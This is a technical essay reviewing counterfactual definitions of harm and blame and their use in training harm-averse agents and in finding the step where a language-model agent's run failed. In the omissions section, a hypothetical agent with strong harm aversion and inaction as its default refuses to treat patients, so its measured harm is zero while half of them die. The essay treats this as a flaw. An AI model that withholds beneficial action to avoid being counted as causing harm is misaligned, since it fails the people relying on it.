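On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula by replacing "without it" with a default action ā that the user of the formula chooses. If the agent took action a and outcome y followed, the harm is

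h(a, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summing over outcomes y*

U is the utility of the person affected, and Y(ā) is the outcome the default action would have produced. The probability of Y(ā) comes from Pearl's three steps, which keep the noise as it was in the actual run. Taking the maximum drops cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

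Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. The allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without treatment and those who wouldn't. Surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, and the default is no treatment.

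| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The harm of 0.1 comes from allergic patients who would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the last column always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, although most doctors would choose the first.

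To make the agent share that preference, Richens and colleagues have it maximize U − λh, where λ measures its aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Treatment 2 would be the better choice only if fewer than about 13% of patients were allergic.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the clever trade. If its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it were responsible for them. An assistant that penalizes harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, makes the trade if its harm aversion λ is above about 12. Below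 that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so mild harm aversion gives her little protection.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. The calculation assumes that a patient who responds unusually well to one dose would do so at every dose, which is hard to check in trials that give each patient only one dose.

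A designer could get the same behaviour more simply by giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower reward than deaths after treatment 1, but this works only until circumstances change. Suppose a new strain of the disease reverses which treatment kills people, but both survival rates stay at 80%. The agent would keep choosing treatment 1, which is now harmful. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every objective that depends only on actions and outcomes fails after some change of this kind.

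### What a trial can't show

The same example shows a weakness of counterfactual harm, which is that trial data may not determine how much of it a treatment causes. In a trial, 80% of patients would survive with either treatment and 50% with neither. By the bounds for partly random outcomes, the share of patients that each treatment kills could be anything from 0 to 20%. Knowing that an allergy causes every death after treatment 2 doesn't narrow this range, because the allergy might occur only in patients who would have died anyway, or only in patients who would have recovered without treatment.

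Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a critique of the idea, recommend going back to expected utility. Besides the lack of evidence, they object that comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. Their example is an invented set of results for tuberculosis (TB):

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent TB |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant TB | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
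| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get TB that resists only weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

They rank latent TB above both resistant kinds, and extensively resistant TB just above death. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. So a hospital that switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose ends up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on them than with no treatment.

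The circle arises because the hospital counts patients but ignores how much each one gains or loses, and changes what it compares against at every step. The formula U − λh weighs gains and losses, and with a fixed default it gives each treatment a single score, so its rankings can't be circular. The lack of evidence is the more serious objection, since a hospital that wants to penalize harm has to assume something its trials can't test.

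### Harm as causing an outcome below the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from the 2015 HP definition and use a default utility d instead of a default action. It represents how well off the person should have been, and Beckers and colleagues expect people to argue about it. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
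- H2: there is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused this outcome rather than a better one. As in the HP definition, we may hold other facts fixed.

The surgeon meets H1 if the default is a healthy life, but does not meet H2 if no alternative would have let the patient live longer. Strict harm also requires H3: the person would not have been worse off if the agent had taken the alternative, with nothing held fixed.

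Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car whose driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead and steers into a safety fence, slightly injuring Bob, which has utility 0.5. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him badly, with utility 0. The default is for Bob to be unhurt, with utility 1.

If we hold fixed that Bob's car didn't hit the other car, Bob would have been unhurt without the turn into the fence, so the turn harmed him. It wasn't strict harm, because doing nothing would in fact have been worse, and the manufacturer can use this as a defence. But Bob says he could have steered around the other car if his car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the turn was strict harm.

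### A thief with a rival

The two definitions give different results in cases of preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0.

If Alice's default action is "don't steal", the counterfactual harm is 0, because Eve would have taken the clubs if Alice hadn't, leaving Bob just as badly off. Under the causal definition, we take having the clubs as Bob's default and hold fixed that Eve stole nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

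Richens and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Total harm counts everything that follows from the action, including its effect on Eve. Direct harm, which in this case is 1, leaves out that effect by keeping Eve's behaviour as it was. Beckers and colleagues object that this only imitates the HP definition's method of holding facts fixed. They argue that without a rule for which effects to leave out, the modeller has too much freedom to get the answer they want.

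Richens and colleagues defend the freedom with two cases that have the same equations. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second. Direct harm gives the right answer in the first case and total harm gives it in the second, so no rule based only on the equations and utilities can handle both.

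They also argue that the causal definition counts too many cases as harm, because it inherits the problem of the bodyguard who could not win. In their version, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the causal definition, the officer still harmed the soldier, because we may hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed. H3 doesn't rule this out, since the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had tried.

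An investigator can report both total and direct harm and explain the difference. But training an agent requires a single penalty, so the designer has to decide in advance whether stealing from someone is acceptable when a worse thief is on the way.

### Learning not to burn down the forest

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent to avoid being to blame for a disaster. The agent camps in a dry forest, where it earns 10 for using a safe site and 20 for using an unsafe one that is easier to reach. A campfire at the unsafe site burns down the forest. If the agent camps safely, a pyromaniac eventually burns it down anyway. The agent loses 100 in either case, so its total is −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, and an ordinary agent learns to burn down the forest.

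Herlau changes the penalty for the fire. The designer supplies a causal model in which the forest burns if the agent camps unsafely or the pyromaniac starts a fire. After each run, the method finds the actual causes of the fire, using the older HP definition of 2005, and computes the agent's blame for each one:

B = 1 − T/T⁺

T is the expected number of steps until that cause occurs, given what the agent did, and T⁺ is the longest the agent could have delayed it. If the agent could have avoided an unsafe campfire for 100 steps but lights one in the next step, its blame, B, is 0.99. Nothing the agent does affects when the pyromaniac strikes, so T equals T⁺ and B is 0. The method stores T⁺ from earlier steps, so the agent is still blamed for an early action with a delayed effect. The penalty is 100 times the highest blame for any cause.

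Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind and tested each on 100 runs. The returns below include the full cost of the fire, whoever started it:

| | Ordinary agent | Agent penalized for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Actions always work | −80.0 | −90.0 |
| Actions work 70% of the time | −82.3 | −90.6 |

The penalized agents gave up 10 points to camp safely. When actions always worked, the estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire.

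Herlau describes this as a constraint, but it is only a penalty for being to blame. If the unsafe site had earned more than about 109 instead of 20, the reward would have outweighed the penalty for burning down the forest. The experiment also hardly tests actual causation. A run ends when the forest burns, usually before the pyromaniac has acted, so the model records no second fire. In those runs the unsafe campfire is an ordinary but-for cause, which a much simpler test would have found.

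The causal model in the experiment has only a few variables, and the designer also specifies how they relate to the states of the MDP. A robot with a camera would have to work this out itself. Chuck and colleagues suggest checking learned policies for causes such as "I caused injury to this person", but warn that searching large amounts of data will turn up many spurious causes unless the definition of a cause takes normality into account. Herlau's definition of blame also ignores how much the agent would have lost by choosing the alternative. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) includes a definition that reduces an agent's blame if avoiding the outcome would have required a large sacrifice.

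### Penalizing only the harm an agent adds

A common way to train a safe agent is to keep raising the penalty for accidents until they stop. If some accidents are unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and learning breaks down. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, build on counterfactual harm to avoid this problem. They penalize an agent only for doing worse than a default safe policy would have done from the same state. For a vehicle, the default might be to brake.

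Vaskov and colleagues replay the default policy with the same noise the agent faced, because comparing averages can hide harm. Suppose the default policy is to brake, which would lead to crashes on five icy roads out of 100. The agent handles those five but crashes on five dry ones. The average crash rates are equal, but the agent caused five crashes that braking would have prevented. In simulations of a rover on roads with uncertain grip and of a tractor-trailer being parked, agents trained with a constraint on this kind of harm learned safer policies than agents trained with existing methods. The replay relies on a simulator that reveals its noise, and nobody has one for a real road.

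In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) work from patient records and penalize a treatment by its harm rate, the probability that a reference treatment would have given the same patient a better result. Calculating this rate requires an assumption about ρ, the correlation between a patient's results under the two treatments. Suppose results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 6 under the new treatment and 5 under the reference. Their formula gives a harm rate of 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and 0 if it is 1. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying several values of ρ because it can't be determined from the records.

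In a test on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 0.065 and 0.130, and the average outcome to between 4.9 and 5.7, depending on ρ and the size of the penalty. The harm rate without the penalty is listed as 0.268 for every value of ρ, although the formula makes it depend on ρ, so the results don't show how much the assumption matters. The harm rate also covers only the immediate result of each treatment, so it misses harm that appears months later.

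### Failing to prevent harm

By the but-for test, every agent that could have prevented a harm is a cause of it. Whether each of them did harm depends on its default action. Suppose a patient with the disease from the first example gets no treatment and dies. A doctor who was required to give treatment 1 did nothing, and so did a passer-by. Richens and colleagues would use treatment 1 as the doctor's default action. Treatment 1 would have cured 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. The passer-by's default is to do nothing, so the passer-by's harm is 0 and they only failed to benefit the patient.

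A default utility belongs to the person who suffers, not to the agent. This works well when only one agent could have helped. Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries without that expectation. It works less well for the doctor and the passer-by. If the passer-by could also have given the treatment, a default of survival means that both of them harmed the patient, and a default of death means that neither did. We could give each agent a separate default utility, but to choose it we would have to know what each was supposed to do, which is what a default action specifies.

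The harm we measure depends on which default action we compare against. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is 0, because the prescription is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. The default for the same doctor is then to treat when we ask about neglect, and not to treat when we ask about side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents in which the contract fixes the safe default in advance, so that nobody can pick a more convenient comparison after an accident.

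When a system advises people, the choice of default can mean that its failure to help doesn't count as harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) takes the human expert deciding alone as the default. The system therefore does harm only if it leads an expert to a wrong answer when the expert would have been right unaided. Failing to correct an expert's mistake is not harm, even if the system could easily have corrected it.

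Herlau's formula is much stricter about omissions, because T⁺ comes from the action that would have delayed the event longest. Suppose the camper could have hidden the pyromaniac's matches and delayed the fire from 10 steps to 100. The blame for doing nothing would then be 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. The camper in the experiment had no such option, so Herlau never tested an omission.

With inaction as the default, an agent trained to maximize U − λh can still leave patients untreated if λ is large, even though U includes the patient's survival. If treatment 2 is the only one available, treating a patient scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so an agent with λ above 3 will treat nobody. Its measured harm will be zero, but half of its patients will die, rather than the fifth who would die with treatment.

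## Finding the step that made a language-model agent fail

An investigator can often come close to seeing what would have happened if a language-model agent had acted differently. A hospital can't do this with a patient, because it can't treat the same patient again under the same conditions with another drug. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action, such as a web search or a refund, reads the result and chooses again. The log contains everything the model read and wrote. If the developer can also restore the tools to their state before some step, the agent can resume from there with one action changed.

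When an agent has made 60 tool calls and refunded the wrong amount, its developers need to know which call to fix.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step of a failed run counterfactually. A mistake at step t is decisive if the run would succeed after we replaced the mistaken action with a correct one and adjusted the later actions so that they were correct too, keeping everything before t the same. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, and the decisive step is the step of the earliest one.

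Adjusting the later actions affects which step the definition picks. Nothing has gone wrong before the first mistake, so correcting it and everything after it will always rescue the run if the task was possible. Taken literally, the definition therefore always picks the first mistake, even a misspelled search that the agent noticed and corrected one step later. Most methods that replay runs instead let the agent choose its own later actions. This turns the definition into a but-for test with a well-chosen alternative action. The misspelled search is then no longer decisive, because the agent would still have gone wrong later.

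### Judges that read the log

Zhang and colleagues also published a dataset, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts labelled the decisive steps by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion. Later datasets have followed the same practice. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, annotators apply the counterfactual definition but don't have to carry out an intervention.

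The simplest automatic method is to give the log to another language model, the judge, and ask it to name the step. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best accuracy on Who&When was 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the step. Later papers report higher accuracy for the step. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for judges that go through the log one step at a time, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% by first filtering the log down to a few candidate steps. Without additions like this filter, newer models don't help much. In *ReCast* (2026), judges built on three of the smaller 2026 models found the right step in 30% to 32% of the runs by automatically designed systems, and in 17% to 21% of the runs by a hand-crafted one.

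An exact match is a strict test, and the judges in *DeFA* came within three steps of the labeled step about 60% of the time. But a judge can name the right agent and still name the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a judge using GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the hand-crafted system's runs and the right step in only 7%.

High accuracy can also come from how failed runs are labeled. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents handling airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and by convention the label for such a run is the step where the agent gave up.

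Naagarajan and Streif test for a decisive step differently, by looking for the first action after which even correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures by one agent had such a step. Across agents and tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. When they scored only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the accuracy of the best rule based only on a step's position fell to near chance.

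Who&When has less of this problem. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the automatically designed systems, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time for the hand-crafted one. The best published accuracies that Naagarajan and Streif list are 52% and 28% respectively, so those methods use some information from the log. But these accuracies measure agreement with people who read the same log, and nobody has shown that correcting the labelled steps would have made the runs succeed.

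### Changing a step and running the agent again

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled steps by testing corrections. A language model sees the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time, and the agents continue from there. The first step whose correction leads to success gets the label. The researchers also damaged single steps in successful runs and kept the new runs that failed. They used the resulting dataset of more than 2,000 runs to train a small model that reads logs.

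Some corrections will appear to work by luck, because the agents choose their later actions again after each restart. Suppose the real mistake is at step 15, and any restart before it has a 5% chance of succeeding whatever we change. The method tests 14 harmless steps before it reaches the mistake, and the chance that it wrongly labels one of them as the mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Because the method looks for the earliest successful correction, this error is more likely in longer runs.

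Luck also complicates repair tools. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. When they reran the tasks from the start, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Their system restarts the agents, replays the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step, and then lets the agents act freely. This reproduced the failure 81% of the time. A single targeted change at a suspicious step repaired 20% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 7% in up to three attempts.

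### Two methods that disagree about the same step

CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay both change one step and see what follows, but they choose the replacement differently.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three corrected versions of a step from a failed run. The step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Among the versions that work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. On four sets of tasks, from school mathematics to medical research on the web, it found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

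*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the step instead of correcting it. The agent makes the decision again with the same information and policy, then continues to the end. The effect of the step is the difference between the failure rate over many replays and the recorded failure.

Suppose an agent handles a refund in three steps. It greets the customer, decides whether to open the refund policy, and pays. If it opens the policy, it pays the right amount; otherwise, it pays the wrong amount. The greeting doesn't affect either later step. In this run, the agent didn't open the policy, so it paid the wrong amount.

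Consider two agents that could have produced this run. The careless agent opens the policy 2% of the time, and the erratic agent opens it 30% of the time. Assume that CausalFlow's three suggestions for the second step include opening the policy, and that both methods let the agent decide all later steps afresh:

| Agent | Step changed | Chance that CausalFlow scores it 1 | Fall in failure rate under Causal Agent Replay |
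|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Greeting | 6% | 0.02 |
| Careless | Not opening the policy | 100% | 0.02 |
| Erratic | Greeting | 66% | 0.30 |
| Erratic | Not opening the policy | 100% | 0.30 |

The two methods disagree in the second row. CausalFlow assigns full responsibility to the careless agent's failure to open the policy, while Causal Agent Replay finds almost no effect. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. CausalFlow compares the step with the best of three suggestions from a model given the information that the run failed. Causal Agent Replay compares it with what this agent usually does, which brings back the problem of habit.

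A developer would most want to find the careless agent's mistake, since it will make 98% of future refunds fail. CausalFlow's baseline is better for finding it, while the agent's own policy is the better baseline when an agent that normally works has failed once. Shah's software can also force a chosen action or hand the rest of the run to another model, so its users aren't limited to testing what the agent would usually do.

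The first and third rows show a fault in CausalFlow's score. A new greeting can't help, but trying one gives the agent another chance to open the policy. The erratic agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, so the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Because the score needs only one success, it can't distinguish a useful correction from a lucky continuation, and asking for more suggestions makes a lucky success more likely.

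Causal Agent Replay has the same difficulty, since it assigns 0.30 to both the greeting and the decision about the policy. Shah solves this by naming the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Repeating only the payment doesn't change the outcome, because the agent still hasn't read the policy. The rule therefore gives the correct answer, which is the second step, the decision about the policy.

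However, the answer can change with the number of replays. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of noticing the wrong amount when it repeats the payment step. An ordinary 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least about four replays succeed. With 20 replays, the rule will usually select the decision about the policy. With 300, about nine repeated payments should succeed, and the rule will select the payment. Both answers are reasonable, but a developer wouldn't expect the selected step to change just because there were more replays.

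Shah tested the method on only two small artificial models. In the first, it found the planted step. In the second, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and Shapley values divided the responsibility almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the calculations work when the structure is simple and known, but not how well the method does on a real agent's log.

### The case for executing the counterfactual

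Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, one well-known list of failure types includes failures to verify results, which are also common in successful runs. They want anyone who attributes a failure to something in the agent's history to restore the agent's situation, change only that part of the history, let the same agent continue and compare the results. They would also accept an estimate from a method already checked against such experiments.

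In a survey of 41 papers on why language-model agents fail, two language-model agents classified the papers separately. The first counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or situation partway through a run, and the second counted 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working copy of the situation and let the same agent continue, and the second found only three.

The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the papers came from the researchers' own reading list and the classifiers read only summaries of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge this and say the counts can't be used to bound how many such papers exist. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts. A judge that agrees with human readers may share their mistakes, and only an experiment can expose a mistake that both make.

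If we remove a wrong refund from the agent's log but leave the money in the customer's account, we test what the agent would have done with a false record. To test the effect of the refund itself, we also have to restore the account to its balance before the refund.

### When a replay is not the same run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want anyone who uses replays to measure how closely the replays match the original run. They took snapshots of 24 situations in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program, not a language model, then continued from each snapshot. Five copies of each snapshot, started with the same random seed, always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

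The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every replay matched. In terms of Pearl's three steps, the earlier copies had the right state but the wrong noise. The final result was the same in every case because the program retried when a tool failed, so we don't know how often such differences would change the outcome for a real agent.

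Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. They reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of this difference came from harmless text about when logins expired. When they ignored the printed output, 66 and 70 runs matched, respectively.

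Replays that pass all these checks may still differ in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu took two replays that had produced the same output and database contents, and gave both the same extra instructions to log out and then use an earlier login to add to a playlist. In one replay, logging out cancelled that earlier login, so the app refused the request. In the other, it cancelled a different login, and the addition went through. A developer who changes one step and sees a new result would have to rule out this kind of difference before attributing the result to the change.

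### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replays to test how well language models diagnose failures. The failures come from agents doing simulated office work for an online shop, such as calculating compensation for late deliveries. The diagnosing model is given the whole run and told that it failed, but not why. It must name one step and a replacement action for that step. The test restores the exact situation before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish. It does this five times.

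To remove luck, the test also restarts the agent five times from the same step with its original action. The score, called causal repair, is

(share of successes with the replacement) − (share of successes with the original action)

This control was necessary because 28% of the runs restarted from random steps succeeded without any correction, even though Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agents repeated consistently. A method that counted every success as a repair would have included these.

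The 13 models scored between 32 and 51 percentage points on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45 to 28 when it had to choose the last step of each run, so this shortcut does badly here, although it works on some labelled datasets.

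The results also show how a label can mislead. Canale and Soulis used the other models' majority choice of step as a stand-in for a label. GPT-6 Astra matched that choice on 87% of the failures, which would have ranked it first, but it ranked eighth by causal repair. The models often agreed on where a run had gone wrong, but a model's agreement with the others was only loosely related to its success at repairing the run.

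### A repair need not be the origin

Canale and Soulis concede that their score rewards an effective intervention, even if it isn't at the step where the failure began. In their example, an agent skips reading the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund amount can each fix the run, and either repair can receive the maximum score.

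In one real case, an agent failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 or 80 percentage points. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised it by 60 points.

Someone repairing agents can accept either step 5 or step 40 as the answer, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know why the agent failed. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is step 5, the earliest mistake. Naagarajan and Streif's test would select step 40 if the payment can't be reversed, because the agent could still have read the policy until then. Causal Agent Replay could select either step, depending on how often the agent detects its error at step 40 and how many replays we run.

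More than one step may have caused the failure. The HP definition can count both an early mistake and a later failure to undo it as causes, as in the example of the poisoner who could have added an antidote. Real logs also tend to contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another dataset of labelled runs, 81% of 143 runs have more than one error, with an average of about four. Developers would learn more from a list of each step where a repair could have rescued the run, with that repair and its success rate, than from a single decisive step.

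### How many replays are enough

Five continuations give only a rough estimate for a single failure. If an agent succeeds half the time, the success rate over five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 32 points. Averaging over 62 failures reduces the margin of error to about 10 points, which is enough to show that the repairs work but not to rank the models.

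The diagnosing model's answers also vary between runs. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna a second time, it chose the same step for 74% of the failures. Its overall score changed by less than 4 points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. A developer with only one failed run faces this larger variation and shouldn't put much trust in one diagnosis.

We might need 200 continuations with the replacement and 200 with the original action to bring the standard error for one step down to 5 points. Testing every step of a 66-step run this way would take 26,400 continuations. A sensible compromise is to replay only from a few suspicious steps picked by a judge, although this will miss any cause the judge overlooks.

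### Environments that can't go back

Replaying an agent's run is difficult when the run involves the outside world, because a sent email can't be unsent and a website may have changed. The replay system of Luan and colleagues relies on resetting, isolating or restoring anything outside the agents that affects the run, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Recorded tool results help only up to the changed step, because the agent may then request a page that wasn't recorded.

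When a run can't be resumed from an earlier step, some methods judge what would have happened instead. For the two sets of web-search tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. They checked 30 of the repairs on each set by hand and found that 91% and 86% of the ones the model accepted were right. That is fairly accurate, but a table that lists these judged counterfactuals beside executed ones makes them look like stronger evidence than they are.

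### Repairs that bring in new knowledge

In the refund example, CausalFlow can also give the payment a score of 1 if the model that suggests corrections has the right amount. The agent didn't have it and could have paid it only by luck. With enough outside knowledge, we could make the run succeed by correcting the first step, putting the right amount into the greeting. Every step would then pass the test, so the earliest step to pass would always be the first step of the run.

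Both AgenTracer and CausalFlow give the correcting model the correct answer. AgenTracer's corrections are supposed to fix only the local error without revealing the whole solution, and CausalFlow tells the model not to use the answer directly. But when Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions. CausalFlow had repaired only 22% of failures there in the main experiment, so many of those repairs may have depended on information the agent had never found, despite the instruction.

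Canale and Soulis limit this by withholding the reason for the failure and discarding or shortening free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan. But the diagnosing model can still work out the correct refund and pay it. Such a repair shows that a more capable agent could have avoided the failure at that step, though the agent that failed might not have been able to.

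A replacement that only opens the policy is a fairer test. If the agent then pays the right amount, it was able to do the task but had missed some information. In ReplayRCA, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped gained 41 points on average, compared with 47 for those that redid the faulty action. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different failures, but it suggests that many of these agents could have finished the task if they had read what they skipped.
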